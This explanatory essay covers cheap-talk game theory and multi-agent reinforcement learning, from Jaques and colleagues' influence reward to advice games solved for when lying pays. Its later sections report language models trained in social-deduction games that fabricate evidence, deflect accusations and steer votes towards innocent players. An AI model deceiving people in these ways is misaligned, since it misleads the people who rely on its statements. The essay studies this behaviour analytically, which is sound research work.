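# Whether rewarded communication can be used to deceive, and when repeated interaction stops lying from paying

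## What rewarded communication, lying and repeated interaction mean

Rewarded communication is an arrangement in which one agent, a person or a computer program, earns something when its messages change what another agent does. Suppose an adviser knows each morning which of two roads into town is clear, and earns a fee whenever a driver follows its advice. The adviser earns the fee whether the advice is good or bad, so the fee itself doesn't reward honesty. Any pressure to be honest has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the driver, who may stop listening. Game theorists have studied for decades whether advisers in such exchanges will inform or mislead, mostly with people and firms in mind. The same question now arises for programs that learn to send messages by trial and error.

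### Senders, receivers and cheap talk

The sender has information and sends a message, and the receiver reads it and acts. A message is cheap talk when it is free to send, binds nobody, and affects payoffs (what each side gains or loses) only through what the receiver does. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) contrasts a doctor's diploma with a telephone message from an old friend. The telephone message is cheap talk because anyone can leave any message at almost no expense, whereas a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties.

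A message can be credible even when sending it does not itself affect the sender's payoff. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a firm called Rayco must assign a new employee, Sally, to a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco initially considers the two equally likely. Rayco benefits when the job matches her ability, and in the simplest version, Sally does too. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She has no reason to lie, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

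If one payoff changes, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it. Her claim would then be uninformative. Rayco earns 1 from placing an able worker correctly and 3 from placing a less able one correctly. If both types are equally likely, it expects 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it gives her the undemanding job regardless of what she says. A high-ability Sally then gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got if Rayco could believe her.

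Game theorists call it babbling when messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, points out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when both sides want the same thing. Senders have no reason to be informative if nobody listens, and receivers have no reason to listen if the messages are noise. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd between people who share a language and have no motive to lie. But their argument depends on the shared language, and programs that start with a handful of meaningless symbols don't have one.

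Most real cases fall between the two versions of Sally's story. She would like Rayco to think she is a little abler than she is, but not so able that she lands in a job she cannot do. Farrell and Rabin explain that if the exaggeration she wants is small enough, Rayco can believe a vague claim such as "above average", even though it could not believe an exact score.

### How a reward becomes a policy

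The adviser on the two roads might be a program that learns by reinforcement learning. Such a program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions or messages. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Policy gradient methods, a large family, typically start from a policy that acts more or less at random, run it for an episode (one play of the game from start to finish) and add up the rewards. They then raise the probability of actions that led to high totals and lower the probability of actions that led to low ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives this update in full. After many episodes, the adviser mostly sends the kinds of message that earned fees in earlier ones. Training makes whichever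 messages earned more, honest or misleading, more frequent, so deception can appear without anyone intending it.

In *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a method from this family and gave them an extra reward for influencing one another. They cite earlier experiments in which self-interested agents did not learn to use a cheap-talk channel effectively, which is roughly what babbling looks like in practice.

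### Lying and deceiving

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying from deceiving, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. An observer can therefore identify a lie from the message, its accepted meaning and the sender's belief, without knowing who heard it or what happened next. A program's "belief" can simply be the information it holds, so an adviser program that has recorded that the north road is blocked lies if it sends the message that means "north is clear". On Sobel's account, a message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. Agents that invent their own symbols therefore cannot lie until a convention has formed, though they may well deceive.

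Deception means causing a receiver to hold less accurate beliefs, to the sender's benefit, with or without a lie. Sobel's definition leaves out the benefit, and he uses the word "bluff" for deception that serves the sender. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* includes the benefit to separate signals that mislead systematically from signals that happen to mislead once. Its example is a predatory firefly that imitates the mating flash of another species and eats whatever approaches. The mimicry spreads because it brings food, whether or not any firefly intends to deceive. "Reward" here means only whatever makes a behaviour happen more often, as it does in reinforcement learning.

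A lie does not always deceive, because the listener may expect it and correct for it. Sellers inflate their claims and referees overpraise job candidates, but people who expect the exaggeration discount it. Similarly, if an adviser always named the blocked road as the open one, it would be lying every morning, but a driver who knew this could always avoid the blocked road by taking the other one.

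A sender can also deceive without lying. The adviser might truthfully report that there was an accident on the south road at dawn, but omit that the police had cleared it by seven. Psychologists call this paltering. A hostile sender can also report honestly for a while so that the receiver will believe its later reports.

A receiver who ignores messages cannot be deceived, since no message makes her beliefs any worse. A babbling equilibrium, in which receivers ignore all messages, therefore contains no deception, even if many of the messages are literally false. So an experiment on honesty among agents may find no deceived receivers only because the receivers ignored the messages.

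By Sobel's definition, a sender can deceive even a receiver who fully understands how the sender behaves. Suppose one of two roads, north or south, is clear each morning, and each is equally likely to be. An adviser says "north" whenever north is clear, and also on half of the mornings when south is clear. A driver who knows this and hears "north" correctly puts the chance that north is clear at two in three. But if south is clear that morning, she gives the truth only a one-in-three chance, when an honest "south" would have made her certain. Sobel counts the message as deceptive because the adviser could have sent another that would have brought her beliefs closer to the truth. He reports that the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani use the word more narrowly, for beliefs that do not fit how the sender behaves, and by their usage this driver has not been deceived.

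The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it matters for repeated interaction. Long experience can teach a receiver exactly how often a sender lies, but she will still act on some of the lies and get stuck in traffic on those mornings.

### Two things a sender can earn a reward for

So far the adviser has earned its fee when the driver followed its advice, whichever road that was. This fee rewards the adviser for changing what the receiver does in any way, so her choice has to depend on the message. If the adviser instead worked for a café on the north road and earned a fee only when the driver went north, it would be rewarded for getting the receiver to do one particular thing.

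This difference determines whether the adviser has a motive to lie. An adviser that is paid for being followed earns the same for "north" as for "south", provided the driver obeys, so it gains nothing extra by lying. Its only reason to tell the truth is that the driver may not obey tomorrow. The café's adviser, however, loses a fee by telling the truth whenever south is clear and the driver would have believed the lie. It is like Sally when she wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability. In a single exchange, Wolitzky notes, no equilibrium conveys any information if the sender always prefers the same one of two actions.

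When the receiver has more than two actions to choose from, a sender with a fixed goal may still be truthful about whatever does not affect that goal. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one, but does not care which. The buyer will take at most one, and her values for each good and for walking away are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She buys with probability one half if the seller tells her nothing useful, and with probability two thirds if he tells her which good is better. He has no reason to lie about this, because both answers lead to a sale equally often.

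Depending on its exact terms, a reward for influence in general can become a reward for causing a particular action. Suppose the adviser were paid only when a driver left her usual road. If she usually goes north, the adviser would be paid for sending her south and would again have a motive to lie, even though the payment seems to reward influence in general. The reward that Jaques and colleagues used compares the receiver's response to a message with its average response over the messages that the sender might have sent. This is close to rewarding the sender for being followed, although a rarely sent message that causes a rare action scores higher than a common message.

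### Three meanings of "repeated"

A one-shot interaction is a single exchange in which the sender's conduct does not affect later exchanges. In a repeated interaction, the sender's past conduct can affect how the receiver treats it later. For this to happen, however many exchanges there are, the driver must learn something afterwards about whether the advice was true, which economists call monitoring, and must connect it with this particular adviser. The adviser then has a reputation, which is the driver's belief about what kind of sender it is, based on its past conduct.

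With learning agents, "repeated" may refer to the rounds of training. Training often adjusts the receiver along with the sender, so later versions of the driver learn to ignore an adviser that misleads. But a policy-gradient update credits a message only with the rewards of its own episode, so fees the adviser loses in later episodes do not count against the lie. This kind of repetition can make lying useless by leading to babbling, without ever making honesty the better choice at the moment of speaking. If the receiver's policy stays fixed throughout training, repetition does not even make lying useless.

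Repetition can also mean many steps with the same partner within one episode. A receiver with a memory can then penalise the sender for an early lie before the episode ends, and the sender's loss counts towards the total reward that training maximises. How much the loss counts depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the next step relative to this one. The agents in Jaques and colleagues' work trained over many rounds and had a memory that lasted from step to step, so both kinds of repetition were present.

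Finally, interaction can also be repeated after training has ended. Suppose a developer fixes the adviser's policy and releases it, and a driver consults it every morning. If she catches it lying and deletes it, the policy doesn't change, because no update follows. A fixed policy adapts to lost trust only if training has already produced that response, for instance by pairing the adviser with receivers who turned suspicious. And if the adviser speaks to a new driver each morning, a million conversations can amount to a million one-shot interactions, unless the drivers share what they learn about it.

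Jaques and colleagues claimed that a sender rewarded for influencing a receiver gains nothing by communicating unreliably when the two interact repeatedly, because it would lose its influence over time. They added that this may not hold in one-shot interactions.

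## Agents rewarded for influencing each other in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues presented the final version of *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* at a machine-learning conference in 2019. They tested whether selfish agents would coordinate better if each earned an extra reward for affecting what the others did. The paper is long and mainly about cooperation. The claim about honesty takes up only a few sentences, where they explain why the agents' messages seemed to be useful.

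### Two games about apples

Cleanup and Harvest both put five agents on a grid, where each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back by themselves, but more slowly when few apples are left nearby, and a patch stays bare if the agents strip it too quickly. In both games an agent can also fire a "fining beam", which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's.

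Researchers call games like these sequential social dilemmas. Each agent has a short-term reason to grab apples and leave the cleaning (in Cleanup) or the restraint (in Harvest) to the others. If they all do this, there are few apples for anyone. Even an agent that cleans while others eat earns more than it would if nobody cooperated.

Each agent is a neural network that takes an image of part of the map as input, carries a memory between steps, and chooses a move. The agents share no parameters, and each learns from the apples it collects, using a policy gradient method. Jaques and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

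### The influence reward

Suppose agent *k* sends a message *m*, and agent *j* then chooses an action *a*. The influence reward measures how far *j*'s action probabilities after that message lie from its average probabilities over all the messages that *k* might have sent:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid m^k, s^j)\;\middle\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

Here *s* is what *j* observes, and the sum runs over all the listeners. The training program computes the average on the right by swapping in the other messages *k* could have sent, working out how *j* would have responded to each, and weighting each response by how likely *k* was to send that message. It can do this because it has access to *j*'s policy during training. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the listener chooses between two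 actions, and picks the first with probability *p* after the message and *q* on average, the divergence equals *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Take a listener at a fork that can go left or right, and a speaker with two symbols, A and B, that it sends equally often. After A the listener goes left 90% of the time, and after B only 10% of the time, so on average it goes left half the time. When the speaker sends A, it earns

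0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits. Sending B earns the speaker the same reward as sending A. If the listener ignores messages, it goes left half the time whichever symbol it gets, so both logarithms are zero and the speaker earns nothing. The speaker can earn at most 0.69 nats at this fork, when each symbol fully determines the listener's choice.

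The reward formula has no term for apples or for whether left was the right way to go. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes the reward as rewarding an agent for its effect on others, whether or not that effect benefits anyone.

In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others through their moves, without any messages. In a small test world, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped, or keep eating. After training, an agent without the influence reward never opened the box, while an agent with the reward opened it in 88% of runs, because a free agent has more ways to respond than a trapped one. Although opening the box helps the other agent, the same formula would presumably also reward an agent for getting in another's way. Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able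 to influence another in a non-cooperative way through its actions.

The same experiment produced something close to honest signalling. In one Cleanup run, a single agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apples learned to use these movements as information about them. To fake the signal, the agent would have had to move when it had no apple to chase, which would have wasted time. An agent sacrifices nothing by sending a false message, so the message experiment is a harder test of honesty.

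### A separate policy for messages

For this experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each network a second output. One output chose moves, and only apples trained it. The other chose a symbol to send at each step, and it trained on a reward of its own:

r = αe + βc

Here *e* is the reward from the game (apples minus any fines), *c* is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the experimenters set. At the next step, every agent received all the other agents' symbols in a fixed order, so a listener could in principle learn to pay attention to one speaker and ignore another. The symbols had no meaning at the start.

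Jaques and colleagues used random search to find the settings that gave the best results, and the best weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, the best weight on reward from apples (α) was 0, and the best weight on influence (β) was about 2.75. The message policy there was therefore rewarded only for influencing its listeners, whichever way it moved them.

In Harvest, the best weight on a speaker's own apples (α) was 1, and the best weight on influence (β) was about 4.83. Because its message policy got full credit for its own apples, a speaker could gain by sending a rival away from a good patch. But shifting one listener's choice between two actions from 50/50 to 90/10 earned 4.83 × 0.37, or about 1.8, compared with 1 for an apple.

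### What the agents learned

Agents with the influence reward ended with a collective reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary agents without a message channel. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same channel and the same two outputs, but whose message policy trained only on the game's reward. Jaques and colleagues report that in both games the influence agents learned faster than these agents and stayed significantly ahead for most of training.

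The Harvest numbers leave out every run in which one agent never learned to pick apples. A group with an idle member overharvests less, so its total overstates how well its agents learned. In Cleanup, messages may not have been needed, since a group in which one agent earned a reward for influencing the others through its moves reached 190 without them.

Jaques and colleagues also measured whether the messages carried information, because a higher game score doesn't establish that they did. Speaker consistency runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each symbol goes with one action of the speaker and each action with one symbol. For example, a speaker that always sent the same symbol while cleaning the river, and never at other times, would have high speaker consistency. The influence agents had higher speaker consistency than the agents whose messages earned only the game's reward.

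A correlation between an agent's messages and its actions does not by itself show that the messages influence anyone. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on small games whose payoffs changed every round, and let them exchange symbols before acting. The symbols predicted the senders' own actions, with a consistency score of 0.20 in the smallest games. This score uses a different scale, but 0 still means no relation. The researchers then made communication impossible by replacing every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it, and the score stayed at 0.20.

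The cause was the network's design. Its action and message outputs drew on the same layers, and layers that learn to sort situations by the best action will sort the messages too, even if no agent reads them. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the score dropped to 0.03. Agents that remembered the previous five rounds showed much the same pattern, so repeated play did not solve the problem.

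Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change what another agent does. The networks in Cleanup and Harvest shared layers between actions and messages, so their consistency scores are weak evidence on their own. But the comparison agents shared layers in the same way and scored lower, so the architecture can't fully explain the scores. The influence reward is itself a measure of listening, and Lowe and colleagues recommend a nearly identical quantity for detecting it.

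Jaques and colleagues also tested for listening by measuring how well a speaker's symbol predicted the listener's next move. Among the comparison agents, it predicted almost nothing. Babbling would produce this result, but so can listening, because the measure averages over situations. Lowe and colleagues construct a case where the measure is zero even though the listener always uses a truthful message, because the best reply changes from round to round. Among the influence agents, symbols did predict listeners' moves, but only when influence was at or above its average.

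Such moments were rare, with a speaker's influence exceeding its own average in fewer than 10% of timesteps. Jaques and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that listeners ignored most messages and responded only when a message was relevant to something they were about to do.

The evidence most relevant to honesty is a correlation between how much messages influenced an agent and how much reward that agent collected. Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 experimental conditions (combinations of settings and random seeds) and found a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Agents that were influenced more tended to collect more reward, whereas they should have collected less if the messages had mostly misled them.

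But the correlation does not show that the messages caused the gain. A lucky random seed or a well-chosen learning rate could produce agents that are good at picking apples and also sensitive to everything in their input, including messages. Jaques and colleagues do not report a more direct test, such as scrambling the messages, as Lowe and colleagues did, and counting how many fewer apples the most influenced agents then collected.

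### Does influence have to inform the listener?

Besides reporting a correlation, Jaques and colleagues argued that influence through messages avoids the danger of harmful influence through actions, for two reasons. First, a listener doesn't have to act on a message, so it can ignore one that contains nothing of value. Second, only the reward from the game trains the listener's moves, so a message will change those moves only if it helps the listener earn more of that reward. To influence the listener, a speaker must therefore supply useful information.

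The listener can learn to ignore messages, but only gradually, because training has taught it a habitual response to each symbol rather than a way to judge each message. It keeps that response as long as doing so improves its reward on average. The adviser whose "north" is true only two times in three keeps its influence, because the driver still does better by following it. Messages therefore have to be useful on average to keep influencing the listener, but individual messages can still be false.

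The argument from the listener's reward has a smaller gap when two moves are equally good. The listener then loses nothing by choosing between them based on the speaker's symbol, so its reward never trains it to stop. The speaker still earns its 0.37 nats of influence reward. This kind of influence is harmless, but it doesn't inform anyone.

The fork also shows that being reliable is different from being truthful. Suppose the apples are on the left or the right equally often, only the speaker can see them, and it uses A to mean left and B to mean right. Suppose the listener has learned to follow the symbols exactly as often as they have been correct. The speaker then earns 0.37 nats per message if it is right 90% of the time, 0.08 if it is right 70% of the time, and nothing if it is right 50% of the time. Unreliability does reduce influence, as Jaques and colleagues argue.

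But a speaker that is *wrong* 90% of the time also earns 0.37, because the listener learns to go right when it hears A. One that always says the opposite of the truth earns the full 0.69, the same as an honest one. The reward encourages a stable relation between messages and the world. In Cleanup and Harvest, symbols began without meanings, so a reversed code is just another code. If the messages were English words, a speaker that reversed them would be like the adviser who always names the blocked road.

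### Repetition as an untested explanation

Jaques and colleagues called their result promising but thought it might depend on the agents meeting repeatedly. Their remark that a lying speaker would lose influence over time and their warning about one-shot interactions are interpretations of the results, since nobody measured lying in these games or ran a one-shot version. One could have measured lying by finding a symbol that nearly always accompanied, for example, cleaning the river, and checking whether agents gained when they sent it without cleaning. Speaker consistency can't distinguish these occasions from mistakes.

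Removing repetition from Cleanup could not have tested the explanation under the game's best settings. Those settings put α at 0, so the message policy earned the same reward for a believed message whether it was true or false. Without repetition, the policy would have had no reason to be reliable, but also no reason to lie.

Harvest is a better test than Cleanup of whether deception pays off. A Harvest speaker that used a false message to steer a rival away from a full patch could earn about 1.8 in influence reward and then pick the rival's apples too. It risked losing influence later, but only if the rival discovered the lie, remembered it and could tell who had sent the message. Discovery is doubtful because each agent sees only part of the map and may never learn what was in a patch it turned away from.

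Jaques and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's theory, in which messages carry less information as the interests of the two sides diverge. Diverging interests could explain the weaker correlation in Harvest, where every agent competes for the same apples and some of the influence may have been harmful. But the data aren't enough to tell, because the sampled conditions varied many settings at once and the two games differ in much besides the speaker's motive.

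The phrase "over time" also leaves open whether listeners start ignoring a liar within an episode or only over the course of training. Jaques and colleagues could have wiped the listeners' memories at each step to see how much memory mattered, or held their policies fixed to see how much training mattered. They did neither, so their results can't show which kind of repetition, if either, kept the messages useful.

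### Later tests of the influence reward

Later researchers mostly asked whether the reward improves cooperation, and their results are less impressive than the original ones. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five agents in both games with several kinds of extra reward. They used the version of the influence reward in which agents influence each other through moves, and gave it to all five agents. In Cleanup, these agents did only marginally better than agents with no extra reward, and about as well as agents with a curiosity bonus, which rewarded them for reaching situations they could not predict. In Harvest, most methods performed similarly.

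Xiang and colleagues, however, trained for at most a million steps because they wanted to see what agents learn from little experience. The original curves for Cleanup run to hundreds of millions. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares a score of about 200 after 300 million steps, read off the published influence curve, with about 250 after 160 million steps for agents with a built-in dislike of unequal rewards. That comparison relies on other people's graphs, so it isn't a replication.

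Heemskerk's (2020) Utrecht master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined influence-type and curiosity-type rewards in the same two games and found no conclusive evidence that they changed the outcome. He used a different learning algorithm without tuning its settings, and it failed in Harvest with or without the extra rewards. Together, these attempts suggest that the gains from the influence reward depend a good deal on the algorithm, the tuning and the length of training. They provide little evidence about honesty, and a null result from a short run in which agents could influence each other only through moves is not evidence against the experiment with a message channel.

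Rewarding agents for the effect of single messages remains unusual. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how researchers train groups of language models, found that explicit credit for a message, worked out by asking what would have happened without it, was the rarest kind of credit in its collection. The later work that most clearly builds on this idea uses hidden-role games, where some players have strong reasons to lie.

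### Language models that earn rewards for changing beliefs

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates move between rooms and do tasks while one imposter, whose identity they don't know, tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone still alive speaks twice in short, ordinary English sentences, and then the group votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

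Before the discussion and after each message, the program queries every living crewmate's vote and records the probability it gives to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities. For example, if three crewmates start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the sum is 0.9. If a message moves them to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum rises to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. A message that turned them against an innocent player would receive a negative reward. The reward used in Cleanup and Harvest would have been positive for both messages, because it measures the size of a change, not its direction.

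Sarkar and colleagues also trained the crewmates to listen, by having them predict the imposter from what they had seen and heard and then correcting them with the right answer. Crewmates given both this training and the speaking reward, on top of ordinary rewards for winning, won twice as often as crewmates given the ordinary rewards alone. The speaking reward contributed relatively little of this improvement, because crewmates that had learned to listen already shared their suspicions without it.

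The crewmates often said false things. They accused the right player and sometimes described things they had really seen, but Sarkar and colleagues also found them making up evidence and saying whatever would win enough votes to eject the true imposter. The speaking reward depends on the conclusion listeners reach, not on the speaker's evidence, so invented evidence for a true accusation earns as much as real evidence that is equally convincing.

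The lie misleads a fellow crewmate, but only about part of the story. She ends up with a more accurate belief about who the imposter is, which is the question that decides the game, and a less accurate one about details such as who was standing near the body. She would have been worse off if she had needed those details for something else, such as deciding whom to trust in the next discussion.

It is less clear whether the speaker lied. Sarkar and colleagues note that their models were small and may have misremembered events, in which case the false statements were errors. They don't know whether larger models would stop making false statements. They consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and propose training for truthfulness directly in future work.

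The imposters are a plainer case because they trained on the same speaking reward with its sign reversed, so they earned more the further they pushed the crewmates from the truth. They learned to talk like crewmates and to respond to accusations by accusing someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to back other players' claims, sometimes including the imposter's.

Each side trained over many games against earlier versions of the other, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. Repetition made the crewmates hard to exploit, but it did not make the imposters honest, and there was no reason to expect it to. The two sides have directly opposed interests, so an imposter gains nothing from a reputation for truthfulness if telling the truth gets it ejected. The roles are also hidden, so a crewmate who has learned from a thousand games that imposters lie still has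 to work out which speaker is an imposter.

In some early runs, the crewmates all learned to say nothing and to vote out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. This won nearly every game in the first round of training, but it would not have worked against an imposter that knew about it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others could not rely on a private convention.

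Other researchers reward the speaker for getting a desirable response, whether or not its statements are true. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a language model list three replies from the next speaker that would be desirable for a player and three that would be undesirable. They then rewarded a second model for rewording the player's statement so that the desirable replies became more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. The method works for both honest and deceptive roles. They added it to two existing systems in each of three hidden-role games, and the deceptive side gained more than the honest side in four of the six comparisons. In Avalon, for example, it raised one system's win rate from 16.0% to 30.9% on the evil side and from 70.5% to 73.1% on the good side.

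Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, studied the deceptive role on its own. Their model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a player who knows which of the others is the Werewolf and wins if the group votes for somebody else. The Minion chose a target and was rewarded when the other players voted for that target and not for the Werewolf. All five models they trained got better at this, by 2.1% to 28.7%, and the most successful one raised its team's win rate by 48%. They warn that a reward for influence alone risks producing "effective but misaligned influence". Each game ended after a single vote, and the listeners were models that did not learn during the training, so players whose votes the Minion had misdirected did not become warier in later games.

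## An advice game worked out, played once and played many times

The games so far have been too complicated for anyone to calculate exactly when lying benefits the liar, but a much smaller game makes this possible. An adviser sees whether an investment is good or bad, which are equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver can't see which it is and must decide whether to invest. Like the café's adviser, this adviser is rewarded if the receiver takes one particular action, whether the investment is good or bad.

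| State | Receiver invests | Receiver does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Good | adviser 1, receiver 1 | both 0 |
| Bad | adviser 1, receiver −2 | both 0 |

### One round

If the receiver invests without knowing the state, she loses 0.5 on average, because she gains 1 half the time and loses 2 the other half. She would break even only if the chance of a good state were two in three. She would learn nothing from the adviser's "good", as with Sally's claim to high ability, because he would say it in both states.

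A more complicated code does no better. The adviser would always send the message that made her most likely to invest, so all the messages he uses must leave her equally likely to invest. She would invest only if she put the chance of a good state at two-thirds or more after every one of those messages. That is impossible because her beliefs after the messages must average one half, where she started, so she never invests and both earn 0.

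If the adviser told the truth and she believed him, she would invest only in good states, and each would earn 0.5 on average. His ability to lie lowers both players' average earnings by the same amount.

### Many rounds

In the repeated game, the same two people play again and again, with a new state each round, and the receiver learns the state after each round. She follows the adviser's advice until he lies, then ignores him forever. Game theorists call this kind of strategy a grim trigger.

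The adviser is tempted only when the state is bad. If he tells the truth, he earns nothing now but averages 0.5 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later rounds are worth δ/(2(1 − δ)) to him today. If he lies, he earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. The truth pays if

$$\frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)} \ge 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If δ is the chance of another round, an adviser at this threshold can expect two more rounds, one of them good. Lying therefore gains him one payment now and loses him one expected payment later. At δ = 0.9 he would lose 4.5 expected payments, so he has no reason to lie. At δ = 0.5 he would lose only half a payment, so he lies at the first bad state. The receiver has no reason to abandon her threat unilaterally, because once the adviser expects her to ignore him, his messages carry no information.

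*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) works through a nearly identical case, in which a construction firm wants a mayor to approve its projects. Only a third of the projects are good, so honesty earns the firm less than it earns the adviser, and δ has to be above 3/4 for the firm to stay honest. Each mayor serves a single term, but she can see every earlier report and how each project turned out, so the firm still has a reputation to lose.

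### Changing one condition at a time

In the basic game the receiver always discovers a lie, because she invests and loses 2. Outside the game, losses can take years to appear, or look like bad luck. Suppose she discovers each lie only with probability *q*. The adviser then risks only that fraction of his future payoffs by lying, and he does at least as well by telling the truth if *q*δ/(2(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 2/(2 + *q*). If she catches half of his lies, δ must be at least 0.8, and if she catches one in ten, at least about 0.95.

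Greater patience reduces the share of lies that the listener has to catch to deter lying. At δ = 0.9, she has to catch two in nine. At 0.99, the discount factor that Jaques and colleagues used in Cleanup and Harvest, one in fifty is enough, provided she remembers the lie and responds to it. The formula also assumes that she never mistakes an honest error for a lie.

Ignoring a liar for ever is harsher than necessary when the adviser is patient. At δ = 0.9, he loses 0.45 if she ignores him for one round and 0.855 if she ignores him for two, both less than the 1 he gained by lying. Three rounds are enough, because he then loses about 1.22. Two rounds are never enough at any δ below 1, because they contain one good state on average, and the payoff of 1 he would lose is discounted. Shorter punishments require more patience: δ must be at least about 0.81 if she ignores him for three rounds, but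 only 2/3 if she ignores him for ever. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, finds the same trade-off in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who punishes for one round needs a partner with a discount factor of at least 2/3, while one who punishes for ever needs only 1/2.

Honesty disappears if both sides know which round is the last. In round ten of ten, the adviser has no future payments to protect, so he would lie, and the receiver ignores him. He then has nothing to lose by lying in round nine either, because she will ignore him in round ten whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and it would apply to a game of a thousand rounds. The result depends on the receiver being certain that the adviser cares only about his payments, since even a small chance that he is honest by nature can change it.

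An unusually high-stakes round can also lead the adviser to lie. At δ = 0.9, the future payments he expects from staying honest are worth 4.5 ordinary payments, so he lies in any bad round that pays more than 4.5 times the usual amount. If the receiver can see the size of the stake, she can ignore him in that round and keep trusting him in the others, but she loses heavily if only he can see it.

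The last change makes investing safer for the receiver but leaves her unable to punish the adviser for lying. If investing in a bad state costs her only 0.5 instead of 2, investing blind earns her 0.25 on average, so she invests even when she has no useful advice. An adviser whom she ignores then earns 1 in every round, twice what he would earn by being honest, so he lies however patient he is. This happens whenever the bad-state loss is below 1. Jaques and colleagues argued that a liar loses influence, which is true here too, but this adviser doesn't need influence because she invests anyway.

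### Lying only some of the time

An adviser might hope to earn more than he would by being honest if he lies rarely enough to stay believable. In the basic game, where a bad investment costs 2, he could say "good" in every good state and in half of the bad ones. His "good" would then be true two times in three, like the earlier adviser's "north". The receiver would be only just willing to invest, because she would average 0 a round. The adviser would average 0.75, compared with 0.5 if he were honest.

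Best and Quigley show why repetition doesn't allow this when each receiver cares only about her own round, even if she can see the whole record. An adviser who lies in some bad states but not others must be equally happy either way, or he would always choose the better option. A lie earns him 1 immediately, so it must also reduce his later payoff by 1 through lost trust. Suppose he happens to tell the truth in every bad state. He loses nothing by this, because he was indifferent each time, but he earns only what an honest adviser earns, so his average can't exceed 0.5. If he does lie occasionally, receivers alternate between trusting him and ignoring him, and both sides lose during the periods without trust.

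Nobody can check a probability, so when the receiver discovers a lie, she can't tell whether it belonged to the half that the adviser was supposed to tell. Best and Quigley propose a device called a "Coin and Cup". The adviser privately looks at a coin before he speaks, and everyone sees it after the receiver has decided. If he lies only when the coin shows heads, she can confirm afterwards that he kept to the rule, so she has no reason to punish him.

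In the advice game he then earns the full 0.75. He also needs less patience than an honest adviser, because he would lose a more profitable future by breaking the rule. A δ of at least 4/7 (about 0.57) is enough. The receiver knows exactly how often he lies but gains nothing from his advice. Repetition here supports deception in Sobel's sense, and a more detailed record makes it possible.

### When the two sides partly agree

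The adviser in this game always wants the same thing, but advisers often want roughly what the receiver wants, only a little more of it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what such an adviser and the receiver can say to each other in a single round in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

In the standard example, the state θ can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. For example, θ might be the right budget for a project, as a share of the maximum. The receiver chooses a budget *a* and wants it to match θ, while the adviser wants it to exceed θ by a bias *b*. Their payoffs are −(*a* − θ)² and −(*a* − θ − *b*)², so both dislike large errors much more than small ones.

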